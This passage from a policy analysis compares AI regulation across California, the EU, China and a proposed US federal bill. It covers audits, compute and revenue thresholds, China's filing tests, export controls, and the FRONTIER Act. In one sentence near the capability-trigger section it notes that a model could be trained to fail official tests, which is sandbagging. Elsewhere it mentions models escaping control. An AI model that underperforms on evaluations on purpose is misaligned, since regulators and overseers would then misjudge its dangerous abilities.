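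The final law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such presumption. GovBuddy's summary above the text still describes a state AI commission that legislators had removed. The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to create a system for recognising expert auditors (independent verification organisations) by 1 January 2028. A September executive order moved the deadline for their application requirements forward to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

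SB 813 doesn't require developers to get an audit, and a company isn't liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's article suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. The wording could also help a victim if the audit found a serious weakness and the company ignored it.

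SB 813's clause about lawsuits applies to companies of any size, so a small developer could voluntarily hire an auditor and use the results to defend itself. The bill defines a "covered" audit as one that checks controls necessary for compliance with state law, and a developer outside SB 53 may have no such controls. But the clause about lawsuits refers only to "an audit" that follows the standards, so a court could probably still consider the results.

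### Frontier AI laws as evidence of reasonable care

The three state frontier AI laws leave civil penalties to the attorney general, and the private claims in California's and Illinois's laws are for whistleblowers. A victim who wanted to sue under one of these laws would have to persuade a court that the legislature meant to allow it. Courts are reluctant to infer this when a law already lets a public official enforce it. The EU AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation either.

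A victim could still use these laws as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. The Lawfare article on developers' general duty explains that courts can consider whether a company broke a statute or failed to follow industry standards. In some states, breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. A developer below the compute threshold hasn't broken the statute, so the victim would need to rely on industry standards.

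Following industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a company that follows it can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible after boats without working radios failed to receive storm warnings. Few tugboat companies provided radios at the time, but the court decided that the whole industry could have been too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. A victim could argue that a small developer should have tested its model for dangerous hacking ability, even if other small developers didn't test theirs.

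The safety frameworks that large companies must publish could help show which precautions are possible. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also discusses how the EU AI Act's risk categories might influence courts. But a small developer could point out that legislators deliberately exempted it from these duties, and that a ten-person company can't copy every procedure at OpenAI. The argument has some force, although some precautions in a framework may still be reasonable for a small company that isn't required to have one.

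Courts would probably find this evidence most persuasive when it concerns cheap precautions that companies of different sizes already take. A small developer may have a good excuse for not hiring a permanent team of outside testers. It would have more trouble explaining why it released a model without running a basic hacking test, especially since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for extra testing.

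## Comparing China's rules for public AI services

In mainland China, a company with ten employees may have to test its chatbot and file it with the government before launch, even if training the model took little computing. The main Chinese rules apply when somebody offers a generative AI service to the public. They have no compute threshold or revenue test, so they cover many small companies that the American state laws and the EU's systemic-risk rules leave out. They also have gaps, some of which involve the largest developers.

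### Who counts as a provider

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an English translation. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider can be an organisation or an individual, and can offer the service through an API as well as an app. A company that builds a public chatbot is a provider even if someone else trained the model.

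The same article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun said in *平衡与发展* (2023) that this greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured businesses that wanted to use AI for their own work.

The exclusion applies however large the model is. If a laboratory trained a model with 10^27 operations and used it only to write its own code, the Measures wouldn't apply. In California, the same laboratory would have to report critical safety incidents. The Chinese rules probably also wouldn't cover the agent that maintains hospital computers, because its builder sells it to hospitals for internal use.

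The rules can cover foreign companies that serve people in mainland China. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the internet regulator call on other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it. An American state has no comparable power over a foreign website.

### How universal the rules are

China's rules concern AI services, and not every public service has to go through a filing. People sometimes overstate these rules by saying that China requires government approval for every AI model.

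Every provider of a public AI service, from a one-person company to Alibaba, must keep out prohibited content, use lawfully obtained data and models, protect personal information and handle complaints. When providers discover illegal content, they must also stop generating it and report it to the authorities.

The requirements for safety assessment and algorithm filing apply to fewer services. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the draft from three months before the final text would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public, but Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

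The Measures don't define that phrase. A 2018 regulation on online services applies it to forums, chat groups, short videos, live streaming and similar channels that let people express opinions or organise. A general chatbot isn't obviously such a channel, but it can answer political questions for millions of people, so its provider would be unwise to assume it is exempt. A public tool that only sharpens photographs has a better case for exemption.

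The final Measures also have weaker penalties than the draft. PwC's August 2023 summary of the Measures notes that legislators removed the draft's own fines. Regulators can still impose penalties under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. If no other law applies, they can order a provider to correct the problem, and order the service suspended if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

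### Taking a small company through the procedure

Suppose a ten-person company in Hangzhou fine-tunes GLM-5 on business letters and offers the result to the public as a writing assistant. The company has used far too little compute to become a model provider under the EU's one-third test, and it falls far below the American thresholds.

The company first has to work out which of two procedures applies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national internet regulator, describes both. A service normally goes through a national filing, which starts at the regulator's local office. An application that directly calls a model already on file only needs a simpler local registration. Because the company changed the model instead of calling a filed one directly, it probably needs the national filing.

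It then has to assess the service. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the relevant national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting through. The standard took effect in November 2025, and its suggested assessment methods include these minimums:

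| What the company prepares or checks | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | – |
| Questions about harmful content | 2,000, updated monthly | 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
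| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At most 5% refused |

For the harmful-content test, people check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software checks another sample of the same size. For the two refusal tests, the company samples at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. With 300 of each, the company would pass if the model refused at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.

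The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses all political questions. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, culture, history and ethnic groups, and topics such as gender and health. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects without producing prohibited content, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

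The company can check its own business letters, but it can't inspect the text that Z.ai used to train GLM-5. It would have to rely on Z.ai's assurances or on tests of the model's output.

Separate rules, in force since September 2025, also require the provider to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and to identify itself in hidden labels in the file's data. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider has to keep a record of the request. Labels help readers recognise AI-written text, but they don't address dangerous capabilities.

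The local office reviews the company's assessment, keyword list and test questions before the national regulator decides. Officials can also try the model themselves. Once the service is running, the company must display the model's name and filing number, monitor what users enter and repeat its internal assessment after important updates.

### What this costs

Reliable figures for the cost of compliance are scarce, but the standard gives some idea of the work involved. If writing each of the 3,000 test questions takes five minutes and each of the 5,600 manual checks takes one minute, the total is:

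3,000 × 5 + 5,600 × 1 = 20,600 minutes ≈ 343 hours

That is about two months' work for one person. A company could save time by buying a question bank, but it would spend more if its model failed and needed retraining. The estimate leaves out legal advice, the weekly and monthly updates, and the staff who monitor the service. A ten-person company could probably afford all this, although it would take up a much larger share of its budget than of Alibaba's.

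Delay may burden companies more than the testing itself. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its first application had failed without a clear explanation and that the whole process took months. This is one company's experience under an earlier version of the tests, so it doesn't show how long a filing usually takes now.

The number of filings shows that many services complete the filing process. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the June totals, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the August totals. The October totals come from the regulator's notice.

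| Date in 2026 | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings grew by 26% in four months, while local registrations, which are the easier procedure, grew by 60%. This may be because many small builders are connecting their products to models that larger companies have already filed. That could save them money, but it also makes them more dependent on those companies.

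These totals count services and applications, and one company can have several, so we can't use them to work out how many small firms have complied. They also leave out firms that gave up, launched without filing or never tried. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reports that China had 10,740 companies working on large models, agents, robotics and related fields in June. Many of them don't offer generative AI to the public, so comparing that number with the filings wouldn't give a compliance rate. The number does suggest that the rules haven't stopped a large industry from developing, though nobody knows how large it would be without them.

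### What the tests cover

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The minimum numbers of test questions show which ones its drafters gave most attention.

| Group | Types of risk | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
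| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright, trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, reputation, health |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Seriously inaccurate medical information |

These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the other 870. Three quarters of the required questions concern the first two groups. Privacy accounts for two types of risk and 40 questions, but the standard also requires consent before a company trains on personal information.

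This emphasis fits the government's original reasons for the Measures. An official 2023 question-and-answer document listed false information, misuse of personal information, data security and bias as the problems that generative AI had caused.

None of the 31 types is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures, because instructions for a bomb attack could come under promoting terrorism or violence, and the remaining categories include other illegal content. A company may therefore train its model to refuse openly malicious requests. But the tests check whether an answer contains prohibited material, and a working attack on a browser may contain nothing that matches a keyword list or that a content reviewer would recognise. CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2's refusals.

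The pass rate is also unsuitable for rare, severe harms because it averages over many kinds of content. Averaging works better for minor harms, such as a chatbot occasionally insulting people. If 50 of the 2,000 questions were requests for help with biological weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model could answer all 25 dangerously and still score 97.5%, well above the required 90%. The separate refusal test is stricter, but it has no required questions on biological weapons either.

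Other parts of the standard say providers must look for hidden backdoors in a model, watch for users trying to manipulate it, and have suitable protection when a service controls important infrastructure. Most of these precautions protect the model and its users rather than measure how well the model could attack somebody else's network. CSET's translators doubted how far the government could enforce the stricter requirements, given the competition in China's AI industry and how quickly companies update their models.

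### Guidance and later laws

Chinese regulators have discussed these dangers elsewhere. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks and escape human control. It also discusses how open-source models could help criminals. The harms it considers are much closer to those in the American laws, but the framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

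China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for writing stricter rules but doesn't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. Breaking the Interim Measures could therefore cost more when the same conduct also violates the Cybersecurity Law.

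Rules on AI companions and other human-like services followed in July 2026. They mainly address emotional dependence and the protection of children, so they add little on weapons or hacking. Their draft would have required a safety assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A threshold based on the number of users covers a popular service even if its company has no revenue, but it would miss a capable model with few users.

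### The proposal to control exports

Chinese officials' meetings with AI companies about foreign access have since led to a formal proposal. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The proposal would ban the export of six of them and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

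For the core technology of a large model, including its weights, meeting any one of three tests would be enough to require a licence:

- at least 10^26 operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's leading models

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the third test requires a model to rank in the global top ten, which could be for overall performance, a specialised ability or usage. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts. A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", which is data that could endanger national security or the public if it leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents this as an extra condition for the parameter test, but the law firm treats it as separate.

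The compute test alone would not currently cover any model that Chinese companies have released. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter test would cover four recent models, including Kimi K3. Parameter count is a better guide than compute to which Chinese models are the most advanced, because many Chinese developers build very large mixture-of-experts models but train them with relatively little compute. A developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters, though the ranking test might still cover it.

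The proposal also deals with hacking more directly than the Interim Measures do. It would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson on the need to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It is less clear whether these entries would cover a general model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a technology's intended use could matter as well as its ability.

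The controls' effect would be limited by how they treat open weights. The ministry says open-source releases will get automatic licences, and the controls will exclude technology that is already public. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs. With automatic licences, the government would learn what a company is about to publish, but the company wouldn't have to show that the model is safe.

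Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, though the list was still a draft when the law firm wrote on 17 November. The temporary system covers companies that license model weights for use abroad. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites an account run by China's state broadcaster, which reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. That was six days after the announcement, so registration doesn't seem to have delayed them for long.

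The government may tighten the system later. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written before the proposal, argued that Beijing already had the power to stop open releases, and that its failure to use it suggested officials weren't worried enough about the security risks. The automatic licences are consistent with that view, but advance notice of each release would make it easier for the government to refuse one. ChinaTalk also notes that the proposal gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

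### Service triggers and compute thresholds compared

The table compares how the three sets of rules would treat the same activity if it took place within their territory.

| Activity | China's Interim Measures | American state laws | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person company offers a public chatbot using a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Covered, and probably needs filing or registration | Not covered | Not covered unless the Commission designates the model |
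| Laboratory trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and uses it only internally | Not covered | Covered, with heavier duties if revenue is high enough | Covered only for some internal uses |
| Company publishes the weights of a 5 × 10^24 model but runs no service | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered unless the Commission designates the model |
| Builder sells a hospital an agent for internal use | Probably not covered | Not covered | No duties as a model provider |
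| Person runs a downloaded model at home | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Chinese rules do best on the first row. They also avoid most of the disputes about fine-tuned and distilled models, because a regulator who finds a public chatbot doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train it or whose model it is based on. A company also can't escape the rules by training more efficiently.

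China's rules are weakest on developers' internal use of their own models, which matters if the main danger is a powerful model escaping control before its developer sells it. The American laws at least require the largest developers to assess that risk.

Open weights are a problem for all three. Publishing model weights for others to run isn't clearly the same as providing a content service to the mainland public, and foreign downloads are even further from the Measures' purpose. Most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots in China, so they have to test the models behind them. Some of the benefit of that testing may carry over to the published weights, because the standard's 90% test applies to the model's own answers before any outside filter changes them.

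The standard also requires models that run on phones and other devices to include a security module that checks the output, keeps logs and receives updates. Seven services of this kind completed filings in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and another three did in September and October. The requirement applies to companies that supply a service, so someone who downloads GLM-5.3's weights and runs them with their own software gets no such module.

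## Choosing a rule that closes the gap

A legislature that wants to cover more than the largest developers has several options. It can lower the compute threshold, let a regulator add models by name, test models for dangerous abilities, or measure companies by their research spending. It can also give duties to the businesses that rent out chips, host weights and make DNA. Five questions help to compare these options:

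- Would the rule reach whoever could cause the harm?
- Whom would it burden for little benefit?
- Could anyone check compliance before harm occurs?
- Who could update the rule, and how fast?
- Would a state's version survive federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones?

Four cases show where the options differ:

- GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is good at hacking. Z.ai hasn't published its total compute, so assume it is a little under 10^25 operations.
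- A laboratory that has raised $1 billion and has no sales. It has trained a model with just over 10^26 operations and uses it only internally.
- Evo 2, a biology model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. Evo 2 isn't known to be dangerous, but a more hazardous model of its kind would fall in the same place.
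- The twelve-person company's hospital maintenance agent, built on downloaded GLM-5 weights.

### Lower and tiered compute lines

Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would probably bring in Kimi K3 and might bring in DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it would miss GLM-5.3. To cover GLM-5.3 with some margin, the threshold would have to be about 10^24. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which a university department might afford. The illustrative $5 million compliance programme would cost more than three times as much as the run.

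A tiered law avoids this problem by asking less of developers that use less compute. For example:

| Training compute above | Rough cost of the run | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | Run standard hazard tests before release and send the results to a regulator |
| 10^25 | $14 million | Also report incidents and secure unreleased weights |
| 10^26 | $140 million | Also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor |

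The lowest tier could be cheap if the government supplied the tests. AISI estimates that each run of its simulated network attack costs $46, so ten attempts would cost GLM-5.2's developer about $460 in computing. Building the network and interpreting the results cost far more, but a public institute only has to build the network once.

A threshold of 10^24 operations is easy to check before release, especially for open-weight developers that publish their parameter and token counts. It would still burden the developers of many harmless models, since forecasts already put more than 160 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and the lower threshold would cover many more. It would also go out of date. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 6.8 × 10^24 operations today will take less than 10^24 in about 21 months.

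Evo 2 needs a separate provision because it isn't a general model. A threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, would cover Evo 2, which is well above it. Most of the developers affected would be research groups, so the duty should be small. As a precaution, the Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. A law could require developers to consider such exclusions and record what they decided.

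### Designation in the EU, step by step

Designation lets a regulator bring in one model without lowering the threshold for everyone. Articles 51, 52 and 90 of the EU AI Act and its Annex XIII set out the procedure:

1. The Commission starts a case on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel has to give its reasons and identify the provider.
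2. The Commission gathers evidence. It can request documents from the provider, and anyone can download and test an open-weight model.
3. It assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII.
4. If the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the Commission can designate it. The provider then takes on the systemic-risk duties, and the model goes on a public list.
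5. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons.

Annex XIII has seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, performance on tests, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. The test criterion includes the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

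GLM-5.3 would be a plausible candidate. If it has the same base as GLM-5, it has 744 billion parameters and at least two thirds of the compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk. Its hacking results are close to those of leading models. But the two criteria about users would understate its reach, because people who download its weights don't have to register with Z.ai.

The main legal difficulty is the word "equivalent". GLM-5.3 was four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so Z.ai could argue that it isn't equivalent to the most advanced models. That argument gets stronger each time a leading company releases something better, although GLM-5.3 stays just as dangerous. A legislature copying this power could avoid this by tying designation to a fixed ability, such as breaking into a defended network without human help.

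The Commission couldn't designate Evo 2 either, because it can only designate general-purpose models, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input.

By the end of November 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP, so nobody knows how long a designation takes. The Act sets no deadline for the decision. A provider below the threshold also doesn't have to tell the Commission that a release is coming, and by the time the Commission acts, thousands of people may have the weights. Designation would work much better if providers also had to give advance notice of models above a lower compute threshold.

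Designation adds very little burden because it affects one provider at a time. But a developer can't be sure beforehand whether the regulator will designate its model, and a regulator under political pressure might spare a national champion or single out a foreign company. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce these risks but don't eliminate them.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies a law to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. For example, a statute might cover any model that completes a standard simulated attack at least once in 50 attempts, using standard tools. This is the most direct way to cover a small model with a dangerous ability, because the trigger applies regardless of how the developer trained the model.

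The EU Act already has a version of this trigger. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. But without an official set of tests and passing scores, a developer below 10^25 has little reason to conclude that its model qualifies.

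A developer that never tests its model won't discover that the law applies. The duty to test therefore has to depend on something the developer can know before testing, such as compute or a plan to publish weights. This filter also keeps false alarms manageable. Suppose 200 models a year pass the filter and five of them are dangerous. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it will flag about 14 models, of which four or five are dangerous. A regulator could examine all 14 closely. With 10,000 models and no filter, the same test would produce about 500 false alarms.

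Developers could also cheat on the official test by giving the model too little time or by training it to fail. Cheating is riskier for a company that publishes its model's weights, because the regulator can repeat the test with the released model. To repeat the test on a closed model, the regulator needs a legal right of access.

Tests are weaker in biology. A written exam shows what a chatbot knows, but judging a model like Evo 2 may require making what it designs, which could itself be dangerous. A legislature could start with a capability trigger for hacking, where tests are safer and cheaper, and use another rule for biology.

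### Company triggers based on research spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers as companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how it protects its weights and uses models internally. They suggest that the rules apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, such as $1 billion.

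According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory that builds such models but has no sales would therefore still be covered if it spent enough on research.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, uses both compute and financial thresholds to define a "large frontier developer." The developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The laboratory could therefore spend its whole $1 billion and still not count as large if it missed the compute or revenue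 threshold.

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Over $1 billion a year? | FRONTIER Act's financial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Yes | Meets both |
| Laboratory without sales | $1 billion over three years | No, unless it spends it all in one year | Meets the spending test, fails the revenue test |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | No | Below the spending test at that rate |
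| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | No | Below the spending test at that rate |

These figures cover only computing, while the FRONTIER Act also counts other AI development costs, such as security and evaluation. Z.ai and MiniMax may therefore be closer to meeting the spending test than they appear in the table.

Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory, but it would also cover any frontier developer with average revenue of about $17 million a year. Deleting the revenue test would be simpler. A company that has trained a model with 10^26 operations and spent $1 billion can afford a safety framework whether or not it has customers.

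The FRONTIER Act's timing is better than the state laws'. It tests a developer's finances on the first day of every month. After the Act's first year, most of the heavier duties begin 90 days after a developer first qualifies. A fast-growing company would wait about four months at most, compared with nine months in the earlier state-law example.

The bill's definition of an affiliate needs correcting, however. It includes a company that controls another "through an intermediary" but omits the state laws' wording about direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent that owns a laboratory directly isn't its affiliate, so the parent's revenue and spending wouldn't count.

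Spending triggers are easy to audit, and companies are unlikely to meet them by accident, so they burden few companies needlessly. They are good at identifying well-funded laboratories but can't identify a cheap model with a dangerous ability.

### Cloud providers, hosts and DNA companies

Rules for intermediaries can work even when nobody can identify or reach a model's developer.

Cloud companies could check who is renting a lot of chips. A training run of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, so a provider would easily notice it. Running a finished model is harder to notice. A rule requiring identity checks for customers who rent eight or more chips would miss a compressed copy of GLM-5, which needs only about five. A threshold of four would cover it, along with many ordinary businesses, though most have already given the provider their billing details. Neither rule would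 affect someone with their own hardware.

The US government is already extending chip controls to cloud rentals, though for a different purpose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A rule like that applies to the customer and the chips, regardless of the model's size.

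A site that hosts model weights could ask for a summary of hazard tests before listing a large model. It can measure file size immediately, unlike training compute. But a threshold of 100 gigabytes would cover GLM-5 and miss Evo 2, whose weights take up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The rule would put some pressure on foreign developers that want American users, although they could use a host in another country.

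For biology, checking DNA orders may be more valuable than any rule about models. Synthesis companies can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This works whether the customer got the design from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook. Many large companies already do these checks voluntarily, so a legal duty would mainly affect those that don't.

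Screening can miss dangerous orders. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past screening software. An update caught most but not all of them. Customers can also split an order between companies, or buy a machine and make short pieces of DNA themselves. Screening rules would therefore need to include regular testing and a way for companies to compare suspicious orders.

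### How the four cases come out

The table assumes that each option is a separate rule, added to the compute and revenue tests in the state laws.

| Option | GLM-5.3 | Laboratory without sales | Evo 2 | Hospital agent on GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws as they stand | Missed | Basic duties, no civil penalties | Missed | Missed |
| General threshold of 10^25 | Missed | No change | Missed | Missed |
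| Tiers from 10^24, with no revenue test, and 10^23 for biology | Covered | Full duties | Covered | Model covered, agent missed |
| EU-style designation | Possible, probably after release | Unnecessary, because the model is above the threshold | Missed | Could reach the model, but not the agent |
| Capability trigger for hacking | Covered if tested | Covered if the law requires tests before internal use | Missed | Covered only if the test includes the agent's tools |
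| Research spending of $1 billion a year | Missed at Z.ai's known spending | Covered in a year when it spends that much | Missed | Missed |
| Duties on intermediaries | Partly, through hosts and cloud providers | A cloud provider might notice the training run | Covered when someone orders DNA | Partly, if it runs on rented chips |

The 10^25 threshold gets the most political attention, but it doesn't help in any of these four cases. Tiered compute thresholds help the most, but they don't cover the hospital's choices about passwords and approval, so the law also needs to place duties directly on organisations that run powerful agents.

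A designation power would be a useful addition to the tiers because it would let a regulator act on a model whose developer had undercounted its compute or found a new way to train cheaply. The spending trigger would cover the laboratory with the least burden on anyone else. A legislature could adopt both without changing the duties of most small developers.

### Who moves the line

Any number in these rules will need changing. The EU lets the Commission do this through a delegated act, a regulation that adjusts a law within limits the law sets. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks to reflect better algorithms and hardware. After the Commission consults national experts and adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months.

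California chose a weaker procedure. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine a covered developer, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations, starting in 2027, and the Legislature has to pass a bill to adopt any of them. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces in carrying out the policy, but the Department can't add a company that the statute leaves out.

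The last column in the table shows how much the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall while a change was pending, assuming that efficiency improves threefold a year.

| Procedure | Who decides | Can it lower the threshold? | Time needed once there is a proposal | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | Three to six months after adoption | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
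| California recommendation | Legislature | Yes | About a year, unless two thirds of legislators agree to act urgently | 3 times |
| FRONTIER Act regulation | Under Secretary of Commerce | No | At least 180 days after final publication | 1.7 times |

The Commission's procedure for lowering a threshold is faster than California's, although drafting the act adds time. The Commission can also use it to raise the threshold, as France and Germany want. In California, elected legislators make the decision, which is a reasonable safeguard when a new definition could impose large costs. California's procedure might work better if the Department's recommendation took effect automatically unless the Legislature rejected it.

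The FRONTIER Act's procedure for changing its thresholds contradicts their purpose. The Act directs the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only "increase" it, and the review every two years covers only increases. Changing "increase" to "adjust" in section 3(f), and extending the review to cover decreases, would fix this.

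### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it would set obligations according to what a system can do. The text instead sorts developers by compute, revenue and spending:

| Class of developer | Financial tests over 36 months | Main duties |
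|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework; yearly audit; summaries of internal risks |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

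The bill places no duties on the developers of GLM-5.3 and Evo 2 or on the company selling the hospital agent. The laboratory without sales would count as a frontier developer, and the bill would treat it more strictly than the state laws do. Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model would also count as incidents, even if nobody was hurt.

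Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless it says otherwise, the order also covers versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This avoids a weakness of New York's deleted distillation clause, which named only one technique.

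But an order has to start with a model above 10^26 operations, so the Secretary couldn't use one against GLM-5.3. An order also binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them independently could argue that the order didn't bind them, even though it applied to their model.

Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier developer's frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Models below the threshold don't have that protection, so the President could still try to use other powers against them, such as export controls, without the hearings and time limits the bill gives the largest developers.

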